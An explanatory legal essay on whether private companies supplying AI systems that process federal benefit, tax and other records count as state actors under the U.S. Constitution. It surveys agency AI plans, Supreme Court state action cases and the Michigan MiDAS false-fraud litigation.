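# State Action Doctrine and Private AI Systems Working on Government Records About People

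## What happens when a private AI system works on government records about people?

Under the state action doctrine, the U.S. Constitution limits what government does and, with few exceptions, does not restrict private conduct. Police officers who search a house without a warrant usually violate the Fourth Amendment, while a landlord who does the same may commit a crime but does not violate the Constitution. "State action" means conduct that counts as the government's own, and the term covers federal agencies as well as the states. A private person or company whose conduct courts treat as state action is called a state actor.

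Judges developed the state action doctrine when government employees kept government files. Agencies now buy or rent artificial intelligence (AI) from companies, and the software reads the files, compares them and sometimes acts on them. If such a system wrongly stops someone's disability check, that person needs to know whether a constitutional right applies, and against whom. The answer depends largely on facts about the records, the software and the people who run it.

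### The records, and why people cannot withhold them

The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement, disability and survivors' benefits, holds the largest collection of records. In its *Agency Strategic Plan for Fiscal Years 2026–2030* (2026), the commissioner counts more than 330 million people with active Social Security numbers and about 75 million who receive benefits each year. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has records of incomes, employers, dependents and bank details. Medicare, Medicaid and the Department of Veterans Affairs hold diagnoses and bills. Food assistance offices record who lives in a household and what they earn, and the immigration agencies keep records of fingerprints, family ties and travel.

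These collections overlap. For example, SSA obtains medical records when someone files a disability claim. In *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims*, Robles (2026) quotes an official who says the agency can obtain a claimant's complete records within seconds or minutes.

People have little real choice about giving the government this information. Federal law penalizes people who fail to file a required tax return, and employers report wages whether or not workers approve. Someone too ill to work can keep their medical history private only by giving up disability benefits. Unlike a bank customer, someone who distrusts the Social Security Administration's software cannot switch to another provider.

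### Four ways a company or its people reach the records

In the simplest arrangement, an agency's employees build the software and run it on agency systems, and no outside company handles the records.

An agency may instead use a model from an AI vendor, a private company that supplies or runs an AI system for an agency, whether as prime contractor or subcontractor. Agency staff still operate the tool, and from outside this can look just like in-house work. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* gives the British example of Consult, a government-built tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and sorts responses to public consultations. Depending on the set-up, the records stay on servers the agency controls or go to the vendor's.

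A contractor may also run the system for the agency. The company then holds or accesses the records, operates the software, and either returns the results to the agency or acts on them itself. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors helped develop 72% of the AI uses that agencies had fully deployed, and that agencies developed the other 28% entirely in-house. Those shares are based on the minority of entries for which agencies gave any development details. They also don't show who operates the tools day to day, only who built them.

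Finally, outsiders may become temporary or permanent government employees and open the records with government logins. The best-known case is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created by executive order in January 2025 and whose staff sought access to many agencies' data. Hager (2025), in *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security*, reports that key members of the DOGE team later took permanent jobs at SSA, including its top technology posts. That episode concerns staffing and data access, not AI as such. A newer program, the U.S. Tech Force, recruits people from industry and elsewhere for two years of federal service.

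Real projects combine these arrangements. A contractor may run a system on another company's model while a civil servant who used to be an industry engineer supervises both.

### What an AI agent does with a file

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as database queries, with little human direction at each step. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a short technology briefing, *AI Agents* (2025), that describes systems that operate autonomously on complex tasks and make instant decisions as conditions change.

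A hypothetical benefits agency pays monthly support to people with low incomes. It contracts with a company to run an AI agent that matches recipients' files against other records, such as wages, tax returns and immigration status. The agent flags people who look ineligible and suspends their payments. No agency employee looks at a case before the money stops. One recipient loses her payment because the agent has attached another woman's wages to her file.

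Before it can do anything, the agent needs a login or an equivalent digital key, which determines what it may see and change. If the company lets the agent use an employee's login, the access log lists everything the agent did under the employee's name, and an auditor cannot tell which of the two opened a file. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, addresses this problem. It proposes that organizations should give each agent its own identity instead of running it anonymously under shared credentials, according to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. A later NIST post starts with the old password-security advice never to share a login.

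The agent uses its credentials to query the databases. It opens the recipient's file, sees an old address, and may look up who else has lived there. It then decides that a wage record and a benefits record describe the same person and joins them. In the hypothetical, the mistake occurs at this step. Even a correct match raises a privacy concern. GAO's *The Federal Government Has Increased Its AI Use* (2026) reports that, according to experts GAO consulted, AI makes it easier to cross-reference datasets, which can expose sensitive facts about people who were once anonymous.

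Next, the agent infers something that no single file contains, such as that the recipient has a job or lives with a partner who earns money. GAO's experts also warned that AI applications can infer sensitive information from data that does not explicitly include it, and that they can produce false statements.

The agent then writes its conclusion back into the file. This step is easy to overlook and probably matters most, because the next clerk or program to open the file finds "ineligible" there, with nothing in particular to suggest that it is wrong. Write access to a central database can also affect many people at once. *SSA ‘corrects’ millions of Social Security Number database files* (Robles, 2026) reports that SSA changed millions of files in its Social Security number database in October 2026. SSA described the work as data cleaning to prevent fraud, and at least one group raised concerns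 about it. The dispute was not about AI as such, but it illustrates how many records a change to a central database can involve.

Last, the new entry triggers an action. The payment system reads the changed status, skips the next payment and prints a letter.

Computers have stopped benefit payments for decades. Older programs follow fixed rules, such as comparing reported wages with a ceiling and flagging everyone above it. Such a program can be wrong about thousands of people at once, but an official can read the rule, run it again and get the same answer. According to Brookings, administrators can trace a traditional database query step by step, whereas the reasoning behind an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit may be hard to explain or reproduce. An AI agent adds a further difficulty because it chooses its own steps and may choose differently next time. It also works on free text,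 such as letters and doctors' notes, which older programs could not handle, and this is a large part of its appeal to agencies with backlogs.

### What agencies run now, and what they plan

SSA is the agency to watch because its files are so large and its officials have been unusually open about their plans. On June 26, 2026, its chief AI officer, Brian Peltier, told an industry forum that agentic AI was ready for mission use. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, he also called the technology "nondeterministic", said it can do things nobody expects, and urged constant testing, including sampling after a system goes live. The strategic plan followed on August 7, with proposals to automate the collection and analysis of medical evidence for disability adjudicators and the drafting of hearing dispositions, the documents that decide a claimant's appeal. A week later, in the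 Social Security Administration's *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026), officials asked outsiders how the agency might use AI and agentic AI across its programs, and which governance models would balance speed with accountability.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) so far has only plans for agents, and the tools it demonstrably has are more modest. Peltier described a chatbot, built on a large language model, that answers employees' questions about agency policy and links to the source. It searches rulebooks, not people's files. *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*, a page from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal computer upgrades, describes a project closer to the records. SSA is using money from the fund to improve its case processing system and a tool that analyzes medical language. SSA's own page, *Super intelligence at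 Social Security*, uses "super intelligence" for all of this, including systems that go back more than 20 years.

The IRS already uses machine-learning models to find anomalies in tax returns, and staff compare the flagged returns with other data to judge the risk of fraud or identity theft. FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026) reports that the agency is now piloting an agent to help process the flagged cases. The official in charge wants it to read the taxpayer's reply, summarize it, assemble the case and pass it to an employee for the decision. He gave no date for full deployment. Unlike in the benefits hypothetical, an employee would make the decision, but an employee who sees only the agent's summary depends heavily on what the agent included in it.

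Officials disagree about whether people can keep reviewing automated decisions. Will (2026) reports in *New TMF investments* that the State Department has $17.3 million for agentic AI, mostly for help-desk work and research, on the stated condition that a person reviews every automated decision. But Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that staffing cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable". He also set conditions, including continuous monitoring and "minimal privileges" for agents (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). This is one manager's view and no department has adopted it as policy, though the staffing problem he describes is real.

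The best count of AI uses across the whole government is the inventory that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, published in April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the biggest agencies, and Brookings sorted the entries by purpose.

| Agency | Uses reported for 2025 | Uses in a category close to people's records |
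|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 89 in health and medical services |
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 166 in health and medical services |
| Justice | 314 | 170 in law enforcement |
| Homeland Security | about 240 | 86 in law enforcement |
| Social Security | about 33 | 17 in service delivery and benefits processing |

The totals for Homeland Security and Social Security are calculated from Brookings' percentages. A tool's category only hints at whether it uses records about people, since a health tool may analyze drug reports without using any patient's file.

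Published figures for the growth in federal AI use in 2025 differ because they start from different 2024 counts. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports 105% growth from an early count of 1,757, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* relies on a fuller count of 2,133. The Global Government Forum article also counts 1,818 uses as deployed or piloted, about half the inventory. Some of the growth is just better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman attributed the jump to changed reporting requirements. The inventory also undercounts federal use, since it omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and Brookings notes that it does not account for AI deployed through DOGE.

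Agencies labeled 445 of the uses high-impact, OMB's category for AI uses that seriously affect people's rights or safety and require minimum safeguards. Nearly half of them, 215, are at Veterans Affairs. The label applies only where AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop she finds that test extremely narrow. Agencies listed another 110 uses as presumptively high-impact and then decided they were not. The agent in the benefits hypothetical would surely meet the test, but an agent that prepares a case for an employee to sign might not.

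### The layers of law

Four bodies of rules apply to the benefits hypothetical. The Constitution, the highest of them, binds the agency, but it binds the company only if a court finds the company to be a state actor.

Below the Constitution are statutes, chiefly the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs how federal agencies collect, use and disclose records about individuals. Congress wrote it long before AI agents existed and has passed nothing comparable for them. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman (2026), in *United States*, a survey of the law on automated government decisions, find no national act that defines such decisions or sets out a general legal basis for agencies' use of AI.

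Executive rules fill part of the gap. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman explain that executive orders and OMB memoranda bind federal agencies, while NIST's framework for managing AI risk is only advice. A president can withdraw an earlier president's orders, as President Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's main order on AI.

The last layer is the contract between the agency and the company, which can settle which records the agent may open, what it may change, and who keeps the logs. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying, issued a policy on AI purchases in October 2026 that contracting officers can use immediately, ahead of formal rulemaking. The recipient whose payment stopped had no part in negotiating or signing the agency's contract with the company.

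## When does the Constitution bind a private company?

The Supreme Court has several tests for deciding whether a private company is a state actor. They depend heavily on the facts of each case, and private defendants usually win.

### The line drawn in 1883

The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, forbids any state to take a person's life, liberty or property "without due process of law", or to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. Congress relied on it to pass the Civil Rights Act of 1875, which made it a crime for inns, railroads and theaters to turn people away because of their race. The U.S. Supreme Court considered five disputes under the act in the *Civil Rights Cases* (1883). Two involved hotels, two involved theaters in San Francisco and New York, and the fifth involved a railroad conductor who had kept a woman of African descent out of the ladies' car. The Court struck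 down the relevant sections by 8 to 1.

In the *Civil Rights Cases* of 1883, Justice Joseph Bradley noted that the Fourteenth Amendment's prohibitions open with the words "No State shall", and he concluded that "individual invasion of individual rights is not the subject matter of the amendment". He also worried that if Congress could use the amendment to punish private wrongs, it could write a complete code of private law and displace the state legislatures. And he believed that victims had a remedy in the state courts. Someone who forcibly keeps a man from the polls commits a crime, but only the state can abolish the man's right to vote, so he still has that right and can ask the state's courts to protect it.

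The last argument depended on states protecting people, and many states did not. Justice John Marshall Harlan, the lone dissenter in *The Civil Rights Cases*, accused the majority of sacrificing the substance of the amendments through "subtle and ingenious verbal criticism". In 1964, Congress again banned discrimination in hotels and restaurants, this time using its power over interstate commerce, under which it can regulate private businesses without any state action. But Bradley's reading of the Fourteenth Amendment remains good law, and courts were still citing the decision in June 2026.

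Bradley accepted that a state acts through people. When a state officer kept Black citizens off juries, the exclusion was the state's own act, even if no statute called for it. Most later cases have been about when a private person or company is close enough to that officer's position for their acts to count as the state's.

### Work that only governments have done

A private company can become a state actor by taking over a job that belongs to government. The extreme example is the company town in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned all of Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, including its streets, sewers and shops, and paid the deputy sheriff who policed the town. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, handed out religious literature on a sidewalk near the post office and refused to leave. Alabama convicted her of trespassing.

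The Court reversed the conviction. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that Chickasaw worked like any other town and that its residents needed free communication as much as people elsewhere, regardless of who owned the sidewalk. "Ownership does not always mean absolute dominion," he wrote. The more an owner opens property to the public for the owner's benefit, the more the public's rights limit what the owner may do there.

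Read broadly, that principle would cover many businesses, and later majorities narrowed it. In October 1971 Metropolitan Edison, a private utility in York, Pennsylvania, told Catherine Jackson that someone had tampered with her meter, and four days later it cut off her electricity without further notice. She argued that a state-regulated monopoly supplying an essential service owed her notice and a hearing. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co.* (1974), rejected that argument. He wrote that a public function in the constitutional sense means a power "traditionally exclusively reserved to the State", such as running elections. Supplying electricity did not qualify, even though people need it.

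The U.S. Supreme Court tightened the test further in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York City had chosen a private nonprofit, MNN, to run the public access channels on Manhattan's cable system. Two producers made a film criticizing MNN, which broadcast the film and later suspended them from all its services. They sued under the First Amendment and lost, 5 to 4. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that government must have traditionally and exclusively done the job, and that having done it in the past or doing it now is not enough. Public access channels did not meet that test because private operators had run them since the 1970s.

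Very few activities pass this test. Kavanaugh named running elections and operating company towns. He said the activities that fail include administering insurance payments, operating nursing homes, providing special education and defending poor people accused of crimes. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation points out that outsourcing makes the test almost impossible to satisfy, because once a government hands a job to contractors, it is no longer one that only governments do. That seems right, and it is odd because the test is supposed to identify private parties who exercise government power.

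Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting for four justices, argued that the city had a property interest in the channels and a duty to run them as a public forum, and that MNN "stepped into the City's shoes" when it agreed to run them on the city's behalf. The majority replied that the city owned neither the cable system nor the channels. Because the justices disagreed partly about ownership, the ruling is a weaker guide to cases where a contractor manages something that clearly belongs to the government.

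### Private decisions that government forces or encourages

A private company also becomes a state actor when government makes it do the thing the plaintiff complains about. The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), concerned New York's payments to private nursing homes for the care of patients on Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes. Federal rules required each home to have a committee of doctors check whether patients still needed their current level of care. One committee decided that two patients should move to a facility offering less care, and city officials prepared to reduce or end the payments to the home.

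The patients sued state officials, saying they had not received proper notice or a chance to contest the decisions. A settlement covered the committees' decisions to move patients to lower levels of care. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the state was also responsible when a home or a patient's own doctor began a transfer or discharge.

The Court held that the state was not responsible for the transfers. A state is normally responsible for a private decision only if it "has exercised coercive power or has provided such significant encouragement" that the law must treat the decision as the state's. New York required forms and penalized homes that kept patients in the wrong kind of facility, but neither rule dictated what should happen to a particular patient. Doctors and homes decided that, using medical standards the state had not written. Adjusting a patient's benefits after a transfer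 did not make the state responsible for it either.

Under *Blum*, a private judgment that a patient needs less care may be beyond the Constitution's reach, but a government office's decision to stop paying is the government's own act. A software company whose output an agency merely acts on could argue that it is like the private party in *Blum*, but that argument would not help the agency.

The Court decided *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* on the same day as *Blum v. Yaretsky*. *Rendell-Baker* involved a private school in Massachusetts that took students with special needs and got nearly all its money from public sources. The school fired several employees, who said it had violated their rights to free speech and due process. They lost because the government had played no part in the firings. According to an encyclopedia entry titled "Blum v. Yaretsky," the two cases ended two decades of speculation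 about whether a large enough subsidy could turn a private institution into a state actor. The vote was 7 to 2 in both.

For the same reason, extensive regulation does not by itself make a company a state actor. Courts look for a link between the state and the specific act, and the regulations may have nothing to do with that act. Metropolitan Edison had filed its disconnection policy with the state utility commission, but Rehnquist did not think the commission's acquiescence made the state responsible for the disconnection. In *Halleck*, the Supreme Court added that licenses, contracts and government-granted monopolies are so common that treating them as sufficient for state action would suddenly bring a large share of American private organizations under the Constitution.

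### Acting together

Sometimes government takes part in private conduct without ordering it. In *Burton v. Wilmington Parking Authority* (1961), a Delaware agency leased space in its publicly owned parking building to a restaurant, which refused to serve a customer because he was Black. The Court found state action. Rehnquist later wrote that the state and the restaurant had come to depend on each other so closely that they were acting jointly. He distinguished Metropolitan Edison's case because the utility did not lease its facilities from the state. The Court had also refused to extend *Burton* to a private club that discriminated by race and held a state liquor license.

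A private company can become a state actor when officials help it with a particular act, even if it has no long-term relationship with the government. In *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil Co.* (1982), a supplier asked a Virginia court to freeze the property of a truck-stop operator who owed it money. A court clerk issued the order before any hearing, and a sheriff carried it out. The Court treated the supplier as a state actor because it had acted jointly with those officials. Four years earlier, in *Flagg Bros. v. Brooks*, the Court had found no state action when a warehouse threatened to sell a woman's stored belongings over an unpaid bill. A state statute permitted the sale, but no official took part.

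*Lugar* also supplied the most general statement of the doctrine. The harm must come from using a right or rule that the state created, or from someone for whom the state is responsible, and the defendant must be a person who may fairly be called a state actor. The debtor could therefore challenge Virginia's procedure for seizing property before a hearing, but he could not bring a constitutional claim alleging only that the company had abused a valid procedure, because that abuse could not fairly be attributed to the state. Complaints against private companies often allege this second kind of harm.

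The Court used a looser idea, entwinement, in *Brentwood Academy v. Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association* (2001). The association, a private body that regulated high school sports, penalized a private school for breaking its recruiting rules. Public schools made up 84% of its members, and their officials, acting in their official roles, largely ran it, though no state official ordered the penalty. The Court held, 5 to 4, that the association was a state actor. Entwinement helps plaintiffs because it concerns who runs the organization, so they need not trace the particular decision to an official. However, few commercial companies have a membership or management like the association's.

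### Duties that government cannot shed, and companies it creates

Samuel Atkins, an orthopedic surgeon, held clinics at a North Carolina state prison hospital under a part-time contract with the state. A prisoner with a torn Achilles tendon said Atkins had refused to schedule the surgery he needed. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the Supreme Court held that Atkins acted "under color of state law". That phrase comes from Section 1983, the federal statute that lets people sue those who violate their federal rights while acting under state authority. In this setting, acting under color of state law means much the same as meeting the state action requirement.

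Atkins was a state actor because North Carolina had delegated to him its constitutional duty to provide medical care to prisoners, who cannot go to another doctor. The contract alone was not enough, since many contractors are not state actors. The Supreme Court preserved the principle in a footnote to *Halleck*, writing that a private entity may "under certain circumstances" be a state actor when government outsources one of its constitutional obligations. The footnote matters because *West* is one of the few ways an ordinary contractor becomes subject to the Constitution. But *West* has limited reach because the Constitution rarely requires government to provide a service.

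Some companies are part of the government, even if their charters say otherwise. Congress created Amtrak, the passenger railroad, by statute and declared that it was not a government agency. Amtrak later refused to let the artist Michael Lebron put a political display on a billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government creates it by special law to further governmental objectives and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Congress could decide whether its own statutes treated Amtrak as an agency, but it could not exempt Amtrak from the Constitution. An ordinary business whose shareholders choose the board falls outside this rule, even if the government is its only customer.

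### Authority has to be real

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lindke v. Freed* (2024) concerned the reverse situation, in which a government official said he had acted privately. James Freed, the city manager of Port Huron, Michigan, posted on his Facebook page mostly about his family and sometimes about his job. Kevin Lindke left comments there criticizing the city's pandemic response. Freed deleted the comments and then blocked him, and Lindke sued.

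The Supreme Court unanimously held that an official's social media activity is state action only if he had actual authority to speak for the government on the matter and purported to use that authority in the posts. The authority can come from written law or from a custom so settled that it amounts to law. A page that looks official cannot make up for missing authority. Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave the example of a city manager who posts a list of restaurants with health violations and deletes snarky replies. According to the extracts in Rieders Travis' *Civil Rights-State Action-Facebook Posting*, she reasoned that the deletions are not traceable to the city if public health is not part of his job.

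The Court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether Freed had violated Lindke's rights. It wrote the two-part rule for officials on social media, and courts should be cautious about applying all of it to contractors, who may cause harm without purporting to speak for anyone. But the first part rests on older cases about private parties. In one, a guard who worked for a private amusement park was a state actor because the county had made him a deputy sheriff. Barrett relied on that case for the point that the source of the power matters more than who pays the wages. For a company, the focus is therefore on what a statute or contract actually authorized it to do.

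### The federal version

Nearly all these cases involve states. The Social Security Administration and the IRS are federal, so the Fifth Amendment applies to them instead of the Fourteenth. It too forbids taking life, liberty or property without due process of law. Its due process clause doesn't mention government, but the Supreme Court has read a requirement of "federal action" into the amendment, as Metzger (2003) notes in *Privatization as Delegation*.

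The Court applied the requirement in *San Francisco Arts & Athletics v. United States Olympic Committee* (1987). Congress had granted the committee a corporate charter and exclusive rights over the word "Olympic", which the committee used to stop a group from holding the "Gay Olympic Games". The group argued that this enforcement was discriminatory. The Court applied the same precedents it uses for states and found no government action, because coordinating amateur sports is not a traditional government function and the government had not made the committee's enforcement decision. Eight years later, the Court reached the opposite result in *Lebron* because the government controlled Amtrak's board.

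The test for whether a company is a state actor is nearly the same whether the company works for a state welfare office or a federal agency. But a person suing over federal work needs a different legal basis, because Section 1983 covers people who act under state authority and Congress has passed no general equivalent for federal officials.

### Is the doctrine coherent, and should the line stay?

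In *Alternatives to the State Action Doctrine in the Era of Privatization* (2017), Martha Minow calls the doctrine "notoriously confusing, if not incoherent" and compares Supreme Court decisions to show why. The Court treated a school that depended on public money as private but an athletic association as a state actor. It also treated the warehouse in *Flagg Bros.* as private but the creditor in *Lugar* as a state actor. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Court found state action when judges enforced private agreements not to sell houses to Black buyers. Forty years later, in *DeShaney*, it refused to hold a county responsible after social workers left a boy with a father who beat him until he was permanently disabled.

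She concludes that these decisions are "bound by their facts, not by their analyses". In her account, politics explains the pattern better than legal reasoning does. The Court expanded state action during the civil rights era, when Southern governments were privatizing schools to avoid desegregation, and narrowed it after the backlash and the appointments of the 1970s. It overruled few of its earlier decisions, so they still stand alongside the newer ones.

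Some of her contrasts are stronger than others. A sheriff carried out the seizure in *Lugar* and no official took part in *Flagg Bros.*, which is at least a difference a court can apply. *DeShaney* is mostly about a separate issue, whether government has a duty to protect people from private violence. *Shelley* is the hardest case to fit. Courts enforce private contracts every day, so if enforcement were always enough, almost any private agreement could become state action. The Court has never extended *Shelley* that far or convincingly explained its limits.

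Metzger objects that the doctrine gives governments a reason to supervise their contractors less, and would instead ask whether government has delegated its power with adequate safeguards. For outsourced government work, that seems a more serious problem than untidy precedents, which courts can tolerate. Under *Blum* and *Rendell-Baker*, a company is less likely to be a state actor if the agency gives it broad discretion.

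Defenders of the line reply that it protects freedom. In *Halleck*, Kavanaugh used the example of grocery stores with community bulletin boards and comedy clubs with open mic nights. If offering a place to speak made them state actors, they would have to accept all comers or close the forum. Likewise, under *Lindke*, if Freed was acting privately when he blocked his critic, he was exercising his own First Amendment rights. A broader state action doctrine would give some people new rights by taking such rights away from others.

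The defense also concerns who should make the rules. Minow, citing an article by the law professors Lillian BeVier and John Harrison, acknowledges that limits on state action reflect views about the proper roles of courts, legislatures and markets. A constitutional ruling is hard to undo, and judges would have to work out what due process means for every kind of business they brought under the Constitution. A legislature can regulate a single industry and later revise the law. In *Halleck*, the Court noted that MNN might still be liable under state law or its contracts.

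The freedom argument is strong for speech but much weaker for a company that carries out a government program. Justice Thurgood Marshall made this point in his dissent in *Jackson*. Private schools may need room to be different from public ones, he wrote, but it is hard to see what diversity is served by letting a private utility skip the procedures that a public one would have to follow. His objection has less force against the argument about courts and legislatures, which depends on legislatures actually passing the rules rather than on the company having any freedom worth protecting.

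## Is a company that supplies AI to an agency a state actor?

The Supreme Court has not decided whether a company becomes a state actor by supplying AI to an agency. *AI Systems as State Actors*, a 2019 essay by Crawford and Schultz, argues that such a company often should be considered one. The essay draws on a 2017 lawsuit over Michigan's unemployment system, but later rulings in that lawsuit only partly support its argument.

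### The accountability gap

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, needs help with bathing and other daily tasks. A nurse assessed her for an Arkansas Medicaid program and approved 56 hours of care a week, the maximum. In 2016 an assessor typed her answers into a laptop instead, and an algorithm cut her care to 32 hours. Neither the assessor nor the state explained why. Arkansas recipients sued and won an order against the program. People in Idaho won a similar case, in which the court found the state's budgeting tool so unreliable that it took benefits away arbitrarily.

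Crawford and Schultz think these victories were incomplete because both groups sued only the agencies, which had done little of the design or testing. A court could order an agency to stop using a formula, but it could not make the formula's developers repair it or stop them from taking it to another state. Crawford and Schultz call this the accountability gap. Arkansas's formula came from a nonprofit coalition of health researchers, so the missing party is not always a software company.

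Houston's school district had little control over the software it used to rate teachers. SAS Institute, a private company, built and ran the system, and no district employee could explain the scores. SAS let one of the teachers' experts examine it at the company's office, on a company laptop, with pen and paper for notes. A federal judge ruled that the teachers could go to trial on their due process claim because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district then settled and stopped using the software. The secrecy helped the teachers' case against the district, but Crawford and Schultz object that it also kept the teachers from testing whether the scores were arbitrary or discriminatory.

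They propose making the vendor a defendant. A court can give orders to a defendant and demand its records, and a company that might have to pay damages has a reason to test its product before selling it. They concede that the argument is weaker where the company is already subject to regulation or ordinary tort law.

### Does the company supply a tool or do the job?

Under Crawford and Schultz's proposal, the Constitution would not bind most suppliers. A company that sells an agency a hammer, a word processor or a web browser has supplied a tool, and officials are responsible for how they use it. But Crawford and Schultz argue that an AI vendor may supply the "core logic, justification, or action" that causes the constitutional harm. They compare such a vendor to the surgeon in *West v. Atkins*, who used his own judgment about prisoners' care, and contrast him with a company that only sells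 the prison hospital an X-ray machine. One of their examples is a Pennsylvania county's screening tool that scores families from 1 to 20 for the danger to a child, a judgment that social workers would otherwise make.

The comparison is useful but incomplete, because *West* also depended on the state's constitutional duty to provide medical care to its prisoners. No state has a constitutional duty to pay for home care or unemployment benefits. A better version of the argument relies on the state's duty to follow fair procedures. Once a state grants a benefit, it generally owes the recipient notice and a chance to be heard before taking it away. A company that writes the notices or decides who gets a hearing has arguably taken over that duty, and the footnote in *Halleck* about outsourced constitutional obligations leaves room for such a claim.

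Crawford and Schultz also exclude general-purpose AI, in a footnote. That exclusion probably had little effect on their proposal in 2019. But a benefits agent built today would probably run on a general-purpose model, so the proposal wouldn't cover the model's developer, though it could cover the contractor that turned the model into an eligibility checker.

### Their use of the three tests

Crawford and Schultz apply the public function, compulsion and joint participation tests, and they are least convincing on public function. They read "exclusive" to mean that the affected person cannot get the service anywhere else, which was true of the prisoner in *West* and is true of someone on benefits. But it was also true of Catherine Jackson, who had only one electric company to choose from and still lost her case. The test in *Halleck* is who has traditionally done the work, not whether the recipient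 has a choice. A vendor would also cite *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Co. v. Sullivan* (1999), in which the Supreme Court held that private insurers were not state actors when they withheld workers' compensation payments during a review of the treatment. Those insurers were handling their own money, and deciding who receives public money is a more governmental job, but a plaintiff who relied on this test alone would probably still lose.

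The compulsion test depends on who made the choices. In Houston, according to Crawford and Schultz, the state supplied the test scores, and the federal government required that type of model as a condition of $4.35 billion in grants. This involvement goes little further than requiring forms, which did not amount to compulsion in *Blum v. Yaretsky*. The test fits better where an agency writes the rule and the company only codes it, because the government has then chosen the result. But it suits Crawford and Schultz's purpose poorly, since it reaches a vendor that follows instructions more easily than one that designed the whole system itself.

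For joint participation they had an actual ruling, from the Michigan lawsuit.

### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began developing the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) with private contractors in 2011 and launched it in October 2013. MiDAS followed logic trees that people had written, so it was not AI in the current sense, though Crawford and Schultz include it in their broad definition. The dispute over MiDAS is still the closest precedent for AI vendors because the software matched records about people and then acted on what it found.

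MiDAS searched for discrepancies between claimants' files and data from employers, other state agencies and the federal government, according to opinions of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. When it found one, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and gave them ten days to reply. Claimants had to say whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. One possible answer was "I needed the money". Certain answers, or a failure to reply, led to a finding of fraud. Many people never saw the form because MiDAS had sent it to an online account they no longer used.

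MiDAS also used "income spreading": when it lacked better information, it prorated a person's earnings over a period. Someone who had worked for only part of the period could then appear to have earned wages while unemployed. When fraud was found, the state demanded repayment, interest and penalties of four times the amount, which it collected by seizing tax refunds and garnishing wages.

MiDAS made more than 22,000 fraud findings, and 93% of them were wrong, so the state falsely accused roughly 20,000 people. Crawford and Schultz take the 93% figure from legislative testimony by Steve Gray, who ran a law school clinic for unemployed workers and later headed the agency.

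Officials switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, the U.S. Department of Labor told the agency that federal rules did not allow an automated system to make these findings. The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, replied that her staff had searched the manuals and found no such limit. An early class suit ended in 2017 when the state agreed to suspend collection, but the suit covered only future conduct and nobody received damages.

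Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued the agency for damages in Michigan's courts under the state constitution. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the time limit for suing ran from the day the state took someone's property, which allowed most of the case to proceed. In July 2022 it held, 4 to 3, that people could recover damages from the state for this kind of due process violation. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October. The claimants did not have to prove that a company was a state actor, because the defendant was the state itself.

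### What the federal courts held about the companies

Patti Jo Cahoo and four others sued agency staff and three companies in federal court in March 2017. FAST Enterprises had adapted its commercial software into MiDAS, CSG Government Solutions had managed the project, and SAS had contracted to supply separate fraud detection software. Because the plaintiffs sued under Section 1983, they had to show that the companies were state actors.

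Judge David Lawson let the constitutional claims against the companies proceed in 2018. He pointed to CSG's contract, which gave it managerial authority and made it responsible for "mentoring" state staff. SAS said it was only an independent contractor that had provided software, but its contract also required it to test, maintain and repair the product. FAST did not contest at that stage that it was a state actor. Lawson had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and the case had gone no further when Crawford and Schultz wrote about it. He also dismissed the claims against the companies under Michigan injury law, so the plaintiffs had only their constitutional claims left against them.

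After reviewing the evidence, Lawson found in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, that SAS's involvement with MiDAS had been "remote". According to BSP (2020), the law firm that represented SAS, he dismissed the company because neither it nor its software had played any part in the plaintiffs' injuries. The plaintiffs therefore lacked standing, which in federal court requires a concrete injury traceable to the defendant. The contract had described a much larger role for SAS than the evidence showed, which is a good reason to be careful with rulings based only on contracts and complaints.

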